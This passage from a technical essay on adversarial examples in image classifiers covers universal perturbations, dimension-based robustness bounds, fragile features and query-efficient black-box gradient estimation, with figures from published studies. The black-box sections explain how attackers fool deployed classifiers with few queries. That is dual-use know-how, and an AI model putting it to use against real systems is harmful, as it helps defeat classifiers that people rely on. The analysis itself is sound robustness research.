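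More than one universal direction exists. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the training pictures and reran the algorithm, they got five different perturbations for GoogLeNet. Any two had a cosine similarity of at most 0.1, which means they were at least 84 degrees apart. They also trained the VGG-F network for five more passes over the data, with universal perturbations added to half of the pictures. This training blocked some directions, but the algorithm then found a new perturbation that still changed 76% of labels, down from 94% before the extra training.

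Most photographs ended up with one of a few "dominant" labels. The researchers suggest that these labels occupy large regions of the input space and so are easy to reach from many starting points.

Universal perturbations also transfer between networks, though less well. They changed between 39% and 74% of photograph labels when tested on a network other than the one they were computed for. *Universal Adversarial Directions* (Choi and Farnia, 2022) describes poor transfer between architectures as a weakness of these perturbations. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos) proves that linear classifiers and two-layer ReLU networks have adversarial directions shared by many inputs and models.

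Recent attacks exploit shared directions with mixed results. *CIVA* (2026) attacks agents that act on video frames of 12,288 numbers. It runs PGD on each frame separately, stacks the perturbations, and keeps only the few directions that explain most of them. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) extends the idea to radio signals, computing a universal direction from the averaged gradients of many received signals. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) had less success with a linear subspace. It took one network's gradients for 9,000 pictures, kept the 9,024 main directions, and searched within them to attack other models. This worked about as well as an attack without a subspace. An autoencoder, a network that learns a curved, nonlinear summary of the gradients, did much better, so the gradients did share structure, but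 a fixed set of directions captured it poorly.

Researchers also disagree on why the directions are shared. One explanation, which *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) traces to Goodfellow and colleagues, is that networks behave like linear classifiers and different networks learn similar weights. Another, summarised in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), is that the decision boundaries near many inputs curve strongly along the same few directions. This is compatible with the nearly flat boundaries that Fawzi and colleagues found, because they used random subspaces. A random subspace contains very little of any few particular directions, so their experiment could barely detect the curvature.

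The shared directions would be hard to remove, whatever their origin. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) moved pictures along particular directions in the input space and recorded how each class score changed. They found that the directions that made a network vulnerable were the same ones it relied on to classify pictures accurately.

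## Is the cause the dimension, the data or the trained network?

Different networks share adversarial directions, so the cause is probably something the networks have in common. Their inputs have many dimensions, they learn from similar images, and nearly all of them are trained by gradient descent. Researchers have proposed an explanation based on each of these facts. If the dimension alone is the cause, every classifier is vulnerable. If the data are the cause, networks rely on features that help predict the label but that small perturbations can change, and a robust network has to give up those features and lose some accuracy. If training is the cause, a better method could remove the weakness without reducing accuracy.

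### Concentration of measure

Take a sphere of radius 1 and paint half of its surface. How much of the surface lies within a distance of 0.1 of the paint? On an ordinary globe with the northern hemisphere painted, the answer is 55%: the painted half and a narrow band below the equator. On a sphere in d dimensions, the share within a distance ε is at least

1 − √(π/8) · e^(−(d−1)ε²/2).

If half of the unit sphere is painted, with d = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, all but about 1 part in 7 million of the sphere lies within ε of the paint. This holds for any shape of painted half, because the isoperimetric inequality for the sphere shows that a hemisphere grows the least of all shapes of its size when extended by ε. In many dimensions, nearly all of the space lies close to any set that is not too small, which mathematicians call concentration of measure.

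Suppose a classifier labels a bit less than half of the sphere "cat". The other labels cover more than half, so nearly every point on the sphere is within 0.1 of a point with one of those labels, including nearly every point in the cat region. The argument depends only on the size of the classifier's regions. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes several papers that use the phenomenon to prove that adversarial examples are inevitable.

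In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied adversarial examples in an artificial problem with 500 dimensions. One class was a sphere of radius 1 and the other a sphere of radius 1.3 around the same centre. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked the network with PGD, keeping each altered point on its own sphere so that its correct label could not change. The attack still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

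They then proved a limit that holds for any model. If a model mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√d,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability p. For d = 500, an error rate of 1% gives 0.10, and an error rate of 1 in 10 million gives 0.23. Making errors 100,000 times rarer therefore only about doubles the distance. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and all of them came close to this limit.

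The geometry explains why the errors are nearby, but not why they exist. The same 500-dimensional problem has perfect solutions, and one of the three designs, a small network with an ellipsoid as its decision boundary, could find them. When it trained on an unlimited supply of fresh points, every axis of the ellipsoid was within the correct range, and no adversarial examples existed. When it trained on only a million points, it still made no errors on 20 million test points, but more than half of its 500 axes were outside the correct range. Their effects offset one another on a typical point, but an attacker could exploit them.

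Real images allow much more robustness at a given error rate than the spheres do. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues defined a hypothetical error set by cutting off the most extreme 1% of digits along the direction in which digits vary most. Digits were on average 6.59 away from this set in ℓ2, whereas an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away. Concentration of measure therefore cannot account for the network's weakness, since a model with a similar error rate could have errors about five times as far away.

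### A bound for every classifier

A stronger result covers even classifiers that make no errors on ordinary inputs. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, consider inputs whose numbers all lie between 0 and 1, so that the input space is a cube. Let U be the highest density that a class reaches anywhere in the cube, where a class spread evenly over the whole cube has U = 1. If the classifier gives that class's label to no more than half of the cube, then a random member of the class is either misclassified or within an ℓ2 distance ε of another label, with probability at least

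1 − U · e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

(This is the bound with a misprint in the exponent corrected by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues.)

For U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is at least 99.3%. The dimension does not appear in the formula, but it determines how visible the perturbation is. A perturbation of length 1 spread evenly over 3,072 numbers changes each by 0.018, or between four and five brightness levels of an 8-bit image. Spread over 150,528 numbers, it changes each by less than one level.

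The same formula applies to ℓ∞ budgets, but the bound is much weaker because ε has to be small. At ε = 8/255 it guarantees nothing, even for a uniform class. Shafahi and colleagues show that some sets in the cube do grow that slowly, so the weak bound is not just a result of how they proved it.

The strength of the bound depends on U. Suppose a class restricts each of 3,072 numbers to half of its range. Its density is then 2 to the power of 3,072, and the bound guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 26. Two random points in the cube are typically only 22.6 apart, so the theorem, though true, has no practical use for this class. Pixels in real pictures vary far less freely than this, since neighbouring pixels usually have similar values.

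In one of two comparisons, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by copying each pixel into a b by b block. They proved that the best robustness any classifier can reach, measured in ℓ2, then grows exactly b-fold. The digit's own ℓ2 length also grows b-fold, so for the best possible classifier, the added dimensions don't change how small an attack can be relative to the digit. Networks trained in the ordinary way still became far more vulnerable, much as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had found with enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures. For networks trained on adversarial examples, doubling the side of the picture doubled the length of perturbation they could withstand, which matches the theorem.

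The other comparison kept the dimension almost fixed and changed the data. MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have 3,136 numbers, CIFAR-10 pictures have 3,072, and both sets have ten classes. The CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the main cause is the distribution of the data rather than the dimension. The comparison shows that dimension is not the whole explanation, though CIFAR-10 is also a harder task.

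### When a robust classifier can exist

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) asked in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* what properties data must have for a robust classifier to exist. They start from the fact that human vision is fairly robust to small changes, so a general proof that robustness is impossible cannot apply to natural images.

Pal and colleagues scale the inputs to lie in a ball of radius 1, and prove that if some classifier withstands every perturbation of length a on nearly all inputs, at least one class must be localised at rate a. This means that nearly all of the class's members fit into a set with a volume of at most C · e^(−ad), for some constant C. "Localised" is the term that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prefer. Pal and colleagues use "concentrated", which is easy to confuse with concentration of measure, an almost opposite condition.

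The proof concerns the inputs that no such perturbation can push into another label. These lie at least a distance a inside their label's region, so they are what remains after peeling a layer of thickness a off that region. When the number of dimensions is high, almost nothing remains. Peeling a layer of 0.1 off a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions leaves 0.9³⁰⁷² of its volume, or less than 1 part in 10¹⁴⁰. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a general result about volumes, extends this to regions of any shape.

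Localisation is necessary for a robust classifier but not sufficient, because two classes could concentrate in the same tiny set. Pal and colleagues show that a robust classifier exists if, in addition, almost no member of one class lies within 2ε of another class's set. This classifier gives each class's label to everything within ε of that class's set. The result does not contradict the bound of Shafahi and colleagues, since a class concentrated in an exponentially small volume has an exponentially large U. The result also gives no method for finding the classifier.

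### The same pictures at four resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether natural pictures are localised. They took three sets of high-resolution pictures: vegetable seeds in 15 classes, food in 30 classes, and AI-generated images that a network has to attribute to one of ten image generators. For the attacks, they shrank the pictures in each set to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. This is more realistic than enlarging small pictures by copying pixels, because the larger versions contain real extra detail.

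To measure localisation, they drew a box around all the pictures of a class, aligned with the directions in which those pictures vary. They then computed λ = −ln(V)/d, where V is the box's volume. A class with λ = a is localised at rate a, and e^(−λ) is the geometric mean of the box's side lengths, where the whole cube has side 1. Measuring the box takes more pictures per class than there are dimensions, so they used smaller pictures here, of 32 to 96 pixels per side.

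| Pictures | Average λ at 32 pixels | Average side | Average λ at 96 pixels | Average side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 0.80 | 0.45 | 2.91 | 0.05 |
| Food | 0.82 | 0.44 | 2.27 | 0.10 |
| Image generators | 1.28 | 0.28 | 2.70 | 0.07 |

The classes are localised, and more strongly at higher resolution. The exact values are less certain, because some of the rise in λ may come from the method. The researchers got at least 30,000 pictures per class by flipping, cropping, filtering and compressing a much smaller number of originals. At 96 pixels per side, each picture has 27,648 dimensions, almost as many as there are pictures in a class, and a box fitted to so few pictures comes out too thin.

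However, even with the smallest average value, λ = 0.80, the bound guarantees nothing until the mean squared error of the perturbation (its average squared change per number) exceeds λ/π, or about 0.25. That means changing a typical number by half of its full range. Real attacks succeed with mean squared errors thousands of times smaller.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained four kinds of network (MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50, and a classifier on top of CLIP, a large pretrained image model) on each dataset at each resolution. They trained each kind without a defence, with JPEG compression of the input, with a denoiser, and with adversarial training, for a total of 192 networks. They attacked each network with small gradient steps that stopped at the first wrong label, and recorded the mean squared error that was enough to make the network misclassify 90% of the pictures it had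 classified correctly.

As the images grew from 64 to 400 pixels per side, this error fell by a factor of about 6 for the most robust food networks and more than 20 for the most robust generator networks. They conclude that attacks get easier as the dimension rises, even though the theorems that predict this do not apply.

That conclusion depends on measuring the change per number. The total ℓ2 length of a perturbation is the square root of the product of d and the mean squared error. The table converts the food-picture results to total length for ResNet-50 with adversarial training, the most robust network on those pictures at every resolution.

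| Pixels per side | d | Mean squared error | Typical change per number | Total ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12,288 | 0.000316 | 0.0178 | 1.97 |
| 128 | 49,152 | 0.000149 | 0.0122 | 2.71 |
| 256 | 196,608 | 0.0000865 | 0.0093 | 4.12 |
| 400 | 480,000 | 0.0000568 | 0.0075 | 5.22 |

The total length of the perturbation rises by a factor of 2.6, while the change per number falls by a factor of 2.4. The same conversion gives a longer perturbation at 400 pixels than at 64 for all 16 food networks. On the generator pictures, the length fell for 7 of the 16 networks, all of them MobileNet or ResNet-50. The change per number is the more sensible measure of visibility, since a picture's own length also grows with √d. But "easier" here mostly means that the perturbation is fainter, rather than shorter in total length.

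The measured growth in these lengths lies between two simple predictions. In random networks, a gradient step of constant length flips the output regardless of dimension, so if this network behaved the same way, the total length would stay at 1.97. If the network ignored the added detail, the length would grow with √d, by a factor of 6.25, and the change per input number would stay the same.

As with the enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures, a network could begin by averaging the extra pixels away. If a 256-pixel network averaged each block of 4 by 4 pixels and passed the result to the 64-pixel network, fooling it would take a perturbation of about 4 × 1.97 = 7.9, compared with the measured 4.12. The loss of robustness per pixel therefore comes from the way trained networks use fine detail and is not forced by the dimension. Using that detail may well make them somewhat more accurate. This explanation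 would also fit the steeper fall on the generator pictures, where Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suspect that networks rely on weaker cues.

Results from the CLIP-based classifiers support the same conclusion. These classifiers resize every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before processing it, so the dimension of the image model's input never changed. The mean squared error needed to fool them still fell as resolution rose on the food and generator pictures. A 64-pixel picture enlarged to 224 can carry only smooth perturbations, so part of the effect probably comes from the attacker's control over finer patterns at higher resolutions.

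Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also proved that, as d grows, the shortest targeted perturbation, which forces a particular wrong label, should become almost as short as the shortest untargeted one, which forces any wrong label. The proof needs the same limit on U, so it is also vacuous for localised classes. On the food pictures, a targeted perturbation had to be, on average, about 1.9 times as long as an untargeted one at 64 pixels, but only about 1.6 times as long at 400.

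### What training leaves behind

Gradient descent can make a network vulnerable even when a robust solution is obvious. Suppose all the data lie in a flat subspace of the input space, as they would if some pixels were always black. A classifier could first project every input onto that subspace, so that perturbations orthogonal to it would have no effect. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove that ordinary training does not find this solution.

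Their network computes

N(x) = u₁ReLU(w₁·x) + … + u_mReLU(w_m·x),

and the sign of N(x) is the label. Training changes only the first-layer weights wᵢ, which start as random Gaussian vectors with variance 1/d per entry. The argument has three steps:

- Each training step changes wᵢ by a weighted sum of training inputs. All of these lie in the data subspace, so the part of wᵢ orthogonal to the subspace never changes.
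- The gradient of N at x is the sum of uᵢwᵢ over the units that are active at x, so it still contains these random leftovers.
- If the subspace leaves out ℓ of the d dimensions and k of the m units are active, the orthogonal part of the gradient has a length of at least √(kℓ/(2md)), with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16).

Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions account for 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10. If the pictures lay exactly in those 216 dimensions and half of the units were active, the bound would be about 0.48. A random network's whole gradient would be about 0.71 long, so training would leave most of the initial sensitivity in place. The network's output on the training points nearest its boundary grows only slowly with d, because training effectively stops once those points are safely classified. A short orthogonal step can then change the label.

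A large gradient does not guarantee an adversarial example, so a second proof shows that one exists. A single direction, orthogonal to all of the data, changes the label of every input in the subspace, though the length of the perturbation needed differs between inputs. This proof applies only to very narrow networks, with up to about 8 hidden units for the CIFAR-10 figures. The gradient bound has no such limit on width, but both results require the data to lie exactly in a flat subspace.

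Random initial weights cause the problem, so smaller ones reduce it. Weight decay also reduces it, because it shrinks all the weights a little at every step, including those that the data never affect. Melamed and colleagues tested smaller initial weights on a three-layer network and MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. The distance to the decision boundary grew for attacks orthogonal to the data subspace and for unrestricted attacks, but hardly changed for attacks inside the subspace. This is Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary in a nonlinear network, with the tilt traced to the initial weights.

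*An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019) proposed another explanation, that classifiers are fragile because they compress their input into a few numbers. For example, an MNIST network turns 784 pixels into 10 outputs. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026) made the idea precise in *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*, for a case where the best possible classifier is known.

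Gao and colleagues take a random d by d matrix A with Gaussian entries and turn every list z of d signs into an input x = Az, labeled by the last sign in z. They prove that inputs of different classes are at least a constant times √d apart, so a classifier that copies the label of the nearest data point withstands steps of order √d. A linear network that outputs exactly the right value for every input must cancel out the other d − 1 signs, so it can use only the one direction perpendicular to the first d − 1 columns of A. The last column has a length of about √d, but its component in that direction is typically only about 1. A step of about length 1 in that direction changes the network's label, so the network has roughly 1/√d of the best possible robustness.

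For general networks, the same reasoning gives a factor of |cos θ|, where θ is the angle between the network's gradient and the line to the nearest point of another class. The worse the gradient lines up with real differences between classes, the shorter the attack can be. The measured factor agreed closely with the theory in nine of ten small linear networks with d = 12; the tenth did not meet the theory's condition. The paper reports similar results for nonlinear networks on MNIST and ImageNet.

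"Compression" seems to me the wrong culprit, though the calculation is useful.

Every classifier, even a robust one, compresses its input into a single label. The classifier for half-black, half-white pictures reduces 10,000 pixels to one number and has no adversarial examples. Robustness depends on whether that number follows the real difference between the classes.

### How much of the input space does a class fill?

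Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study the region of input space where a trained network gives a particular class a probability above 0.9. If this region fills most of the space, every picture lies close to it and therefore has adversarial examples.

To sample the region, they start from an image of uniform random noise and follow the gradient uphill until the class's probability passes 0.9. They repeat this many times and estimate the dimension of the resulting cloud of images. Their main measure is the participation ratio,

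(λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²),

where each λᵢ is now the variance of the cloud along one of its principal directions. The ratio is 1 if the images vary along a single line and d if they vary equally in all directions.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it was more than 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. The values for CLIP were similarly high, and a prompt of random letters produced a region as large as the one for "a photo of a bedroom".

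Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies between 0% and just over 70%. More robust networks had lower participation ratios, down to about 250, and the climb from noise had to go further. In the most robust networks, a few classes had ratios between 80 and 140, and for those classes the climb produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer. For nearly all other classes and networks, the resulting images still looked like noise.

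The estimate depends heavily on where the climb starts. Uniform noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, so a large set of noise images has a participation ratio of nearly 3,072 before any climbing. With an ordinary network, a small step is enough to reach a probability of 0.9, and it leaves the noise almost intact. The figure of 3,060 may therefore reflect the noise more than the network. Images of one uniform colour vary in only three dimensions, and an attempt to repeat the measurement from such images gave a ratio of about 3.

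The same objection weakens the comparison of the 18 networks. The climb is longer for a robust network and replaces more of the noise, so the ratio should fall even if the regions have the same shape. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the climb from natural pictures, and the distances closely tracked those from noise. That supports their claim about distance, but they did not report dimensions for those runs.

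The comparison with photographs is also uneven, because the set of all images that people would call a cat has the full 3,072 dimensions too. A photograph of a cat still looks like a cat to a person after faint noise is added in any direction. A region can also have full dimension and very little volume, as a tiny ball in the input space does. These objections still leave the finding that ordinary networks have regions of high confidence close to any starting image, while robust networks do not. This finding describes the vulnerability in a new way but does not yet explain it.

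### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that an adversarial direction can be a real clue to the correct label, whereas the explanations so far treat it as a mistake. They call any number computed from the input a feature. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary pictures but loses its correlation under attack. A faint texture common in pictures of cats could be one. Training for accuracy rewards a network for using such a feature, whether or not a person can see it.

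They tested this by relabelling pictures:

- Take a CIFAR-10 training picture, such as a cat, and choose another class at random, such as "ship".
- Compute a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network label the picture "ship".
- Store the altered picture, which still looks like a cat, with the label "ship".
- Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on ordinary, unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

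To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. A network that learned only from visible shapes would find no connection between shape and label, and would score about 10% on the test. The new network scored about 63%, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real ships and help to identify them.

A perturbation towards "ship" might add a faint trace of a visible ship, which the new network could learn from. Ilyas and colleagues therefore ran a second version of the experiment in which the new label depended on the old one, so that every cat, for example, was relabelled "deer". A network that relied on visible shapes would then call ordinary cats deer. The new network still classified about 44% of ordinary pictures correctly, so on those pictures the fragile patterns influenced its answer more than the shapes did.

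Salvatore and colleagues object that fragile features cannot explain why a robust network's class regions shrink in so many dimensions at once. This objection depends on the accuracy of their dimension estimates. The experiment also has a more basic limit, since it shows that many perturbations contain useful patterns but not that all of them do.

### Which explanations can hold together?

Fragile features and leftover weights are different mechanisms, and the relabelling experiment helps distinguish them. If it were repeated in the setting of Melamed and colleagues, with random new labels and perturbations orthogonal to the data, the new network could learn the labels from the perturbations. But it would do no better than chance on ordinary test pictures, which have no component in those directions. The 63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 therefore cannot come from leftover weights alone. Conversely,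 the theorem shows that a network can have adversarial directions that contain no information about the classes, so fragile features are not necessary for adversarial perturbations, though a network could have both fragile features and leftover weights.

High dimension could amplify either mechanism, since it gives an attacker more small sensitivities to add up. The stronger claim, that dimension makes every classifier vulnerable, fits the evidence poorly because it requires classes that are spread out, and the measured ones are localised. Training also makes a large difference at a fixed dimension. On the food pictures at 400 pixels, fooling ResNet-50 took a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.91 after ordinary training and 5.22 after adversarial training, with the same architecture and data.

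The accuracy a network loses as it is made more robust can also help tell the mechanisms apart. Removing leftover weights should not reduce accuracy, because they play no part in classifying the data, whereas giving up fragile but useful features should. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues gradually strengthened adversarial training on enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures, accuracy barely fell until the extra vulnerability from the higher dimension had nearly gone. This suggests that the extra vulnerability came mostly from sensitivities that were unnecessary for classification, and that the vulnerability that remained was more closely tied to what the networks had learned.

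## How accurate must the direction be?

Most of the calculations so far assume that the attacker knows the gradient g exactly. An attacker who sees only a model's outputs has to estimate g, and the estimate will point in a somewhat different direction. The first-order approximation shows how much this error reduces the rise in loss.

### The cost of a wrong direction

Under an ℓ2 budget, a step of length ε whose cosine with the gradient g is c raises the loss by about εc‖g‖₂, which is c times the best possible gain. To get the full gain in the same direction, the attacker needs a budget of ε/c. A direction 60 degrees from the gradient therefore gives half the gain at the same budget, or the full gain at twice the budget if the loss stays close to linear over that distance.

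Under an ℓ∞ budget, each input number moves by ε, up or down. A correct sign adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss and a wrong one subtracts the same amount. Suppose the attacker knows the signs for a randomly chosen share s of the input numbers and tosses a coin for the rest. The known signs contribute sε‖g‖₁ on average. Each guessed sign contributes +ε|gᵢ| or −ε|gᵢ| with equal probability, which averages to zero. The expected gain is therefore

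sε‖g‖₁,

or a share s of what FGSM gains. Half of the guesses are right by luck, so the step agrees with sign(g) on a share (1 + s)/2 of the input numbers. With s = 0.2, that is 60%.

In a large input space, the gain varies little from one set of guesses to another. For a photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, d is 268,203. If the gradient's entries are roughly Gaussian, the gain at s = 0.2 has a standard deviation of about 0.24% of the FGSM gain, so nearly every set of guesses gives between 19% and 21% of the FGSM gain.

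### Fooling a network with mostly guessed signs

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) tested how accurate the direction must be, using 1,000 random ImageNet photographs. They set a chosen share of the gradient's signs correctly, drew the others at random, and took one step in the resulting direction with ε = 0.05. With 20% of the signs set correctly, the network misclassified more than 60% of the photographs.

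That rate is a share of all 1,000 photographs, including any that the network already mislabelled. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) reports that, on a similar sample, an Inception v3 network got 208 of 1,000 wrong without any perturbation. If the two networks were about equally accurate, the partial signs made the network mislabel roughly half of the photographs it would otherwise have labelled correctly, which is still a large effect for a step that is mostly guesswork.

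An inaccurate direction can still fool the model because the exact step goes much further than it needs to. To first order, a partial step with s = 0.2 and ε = 0.05 raises the loss as much as an exact sign step with ε = 0.01, or about two and a half brightness levels of an 8-bit image. The partial step should therefore fool the model on any photograph where an exact step of 0.01 would. For the single neuron with random weights, at d = 268,203 and ε = 0.05, the exact step changes the output by about 21, while the output itself is typically no larger than 1. A fifth of that change is about 4, which is still more than enough to outweigh the original output.

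It also matters which signs are right. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly repeated the test on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, counting only pictures the network had labelled correctly. Knowing the signs of the largest 30% of gradient entries was enough to fool the network on about 70% of the pictures in all three sets. If the entries are Gaussian, the largest 30% contribute 58% of ‖g‖₁, so their signs matter almost twice as much as those of a random 30%.

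### Estimating the gradient from loss values

An attacker who can read the loss, or the probabilities from which to compute it, can measure its slope along any unit vector v by moving a tiny distance h:

g·v ≈ (L(x + hv) − L(x)) / h.

This is a finite difference, and its error is at most βh/2 if the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance. A smaller h reduces this error but makes rounding and noise in the outputs matter more.

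Measuring the slope along every axis gives the whole gradient and takes d + 1 evaluations of the model, or 268,204 for the photographs above. A more precise version measures on both sides of x along each axis and takes 2d evaluations. *A Unified Zeroth-Order Optimization Framework via Oblivious Randomized Sketching* (2025) traces this version to Kiefer and Wolfowitz in 1952.

A cheaper method measures the slope along only k random directions u₁, …, u_k, at right angles to one another, and adds them up in proportion to their slopes:

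ĝ = (g·u₁)u₁ + … + (g·u_k)u_k.

This is the projection of g onto the random subspace that the k directions span, so its squared alignment with g averages k/d, and its alignment is about √(k/d). With k = 1,000 and d = 268,203, that is √0.00373 ≈ 0.06. A thousand measurements therefore give a direction about 86.5 degrees from the gradient, which is still about 32 times better aligned than a typical random direction.

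The table gives the number of directions needed for other alignments at this input dimension.

| Alignment c | Angle from g | Budget needed for the full ℓ2 gain | Random directions, c²d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 89.4° | 100ε | 27 |
| 0.1 | 84.3° | 10ε | 2,682 |
| 0.2 | 78.5° | 5ε | 10,728 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 2ε | 67,051 |
| 0.9 | 25.8° | 1.1ε | 217,244 |

The first few measurements increase the alignment most. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 requires measuring about 8,000 more directions, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 requires 150,000 more.

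The table also applies to ℓ∞ budgets if the entries of g and of the estimate ĝ are roughly Gaussian. A step along sign(ĝ) then achieves a fraction c of FGSM's gain, just as under ℓ2. With 1,000 directions, only about 52% of the signs are right, but errors are more common among small entries, where they reduce the gain only slightly. Matching the gain from knowing 20% of the signs would take about 10,700 directions.

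The directions do not have to be exactly perpendicular. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) derives an error formula for independent random directions. If they are uniformly random, k/d becomes k/(d + k − 1). The difference is under 0.4% in the example but becomes large as k approaches d. At k = d, independent directions reach an alignment of only about 0.71 with the gradient, which perpendicular directions would recover exactly.

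An attacker could spend 1,000 queries on one careful step or on many rough ones. Under the smoothness condition above, a step of length t in a direction with alignment c raises the loss by at least

ct‖g‖₂ − βt²/2.

The best choice of t gives c²‖g‖₂²/(2β), so progress depends on the squared alignment. Since c² averages k/d and the step takes about k queries, the progress per query is proportional to 1/d, whatever k is. Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*, proved the corresponding result for minimising convex functions, where their bound on the total number of queries does not depend on how many each step uses. A network's loss is not convex, so this is only a guide.

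The dependence on d can also be weaker. The 2025 paper on sketching describes a line of research in which the resources required depend on the sum of the curvatures along all axes, divided by the largest curvature. This ratio is d if the loss curves equally along every axis, but much smaller if a few directions account for most of the curvature.

### The limit without prior knowledge

Each finite difference gives one linear equation about g. When the number of equations, k, is less than the number of unknowns, d, infinitely many gradients fit the measurements. The least-squares method chooses the shortest one, which is again the projection of g onto the measured directions. Cheng, Wu and Zhu show that no vector built from those k slopes is better aligned with g than this projection. The measurements contain no information about the rest of g, so a guess about it is as likely to worsen the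 estimate as to improve it.

Ilyas and colleagues used the optimality of least squares to argue that the best black-box attack of the time was already close to the limit. That attack used natural evolution strategies (NES), which averages random directions weighted by their measured slopes. They proved a bound on how much smaller the NES estimate's dot product with g can be than the least-squares estimate's.

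However, the bound is too loose to support the claim for realistic values of d and k. With d = 300,000 and k = 100, it allows a gap of 1.25‖g‖₂², but the least-squares dot product cannot exceed ‖g‖₂² and averages 0.0003‖g‖₂². The formula of Cheng, Dong and colleagues supports the claim better, because k/(d + k − 1) and k/d are almost equal when k is much smaller than d.

### Why prior knowledge beats the limit

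The optimality result assumes that g could point anywhere, but the gradients of image classifiers are partly predictable. Ilyas and colleagues measured two regularities.

Gradients change slowly during an attack. Across 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the gradients at successive steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. An estimate from the previous step therefore keeps about 90% of its alignment with the gradient, and the attacker can use new measurements to improve it instead of starting again.

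Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradient entries. The researchers averaged the gradient over square tiles and found that the result stayed fairly well aligned with the original gradient g, even for large tiles. Tiles of 6 by 6 pixels reduce the number of unknowns from 268,203 to about 7,500. If the averaged gradient has alignment a with g, then 1,000 random measurements among the tiled patterns give an alignment of about a√(1,000/7,500) = 0.37a, compared with 0.06 without tiling. Tiling therefore helps whenever a is above about 1/6.

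Their method keeps a running estimate of the gradient, corrects it slightly after every two loss values, and carries it over to the next step. They call it a bandit method, after a class of problems in which a player learns only the result of the action taken. They compared it with NES using 10,000 photographs and an Inception v3 network, allowing at most 10,000 queries per photograph. The last column below counts each failure as 10,000 queries, as Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly do in their comparison.

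| Budget | Method | Mean queries per success | Failure rate | Mean queries including failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | NES | 1,735 | 22.2% | 3,570 |
| ℓ∞ | Bandit, similarity between steps | 1,781 | 11.6% | 2,734 |
| ℓ∞ | Bandit, steps and pixels | 1,117 | 4.6% | 1,526 |
| ℓ2 | NES | 2,938 | 34.4% | 5,367 |
| ℓ2 | Bandit, similarity between steps | 2,690 | 30.4% | 4,912 |
| ℓ2 | Bandit, steps and pixels | 1,858 | 15.5% | 3,120 |

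The usual measure, the average number of queries over successful attacks, can mislead. Under the ℓ∞ budget, the method that uses only similarity between steps has a slightly higher average than NES because it also succeeds on harder photographs, which take more queries. On the photographs where NES succeeded, it averaged 1,214 queries, compared with 1,735 for NES. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) still describes the limit of 10,000 queries as common practice and averages only over successes.

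On a VGG16 network with an ℓ2 budget, however, the full bandit method failed on more photographs than NES did (17.2% versus 11.6%), though the researchers had tuned the settings only for Inception v3.

The gradient of another model, computed on the attacker's own machine, is a further source of prior knowledge. If it has alignment α with g, adding it to k random directions gives an expected squared alignment of

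α² + (1 − α²) · k/(d − 1).

At α = 0.1, this one extra direction helps as much as 2,682 random ones. Cheng, Dong and colleagues used the gradient of a ResNet-152 in this way, with an ℓ2 budget. The mean number of queries per successful attack fell from 1,309 to 745 on Inception v3 and from 673 to 265 on ResNet-50. The ResNet-152 gradient helped most at the start and less as the attack moved away from the original picture.

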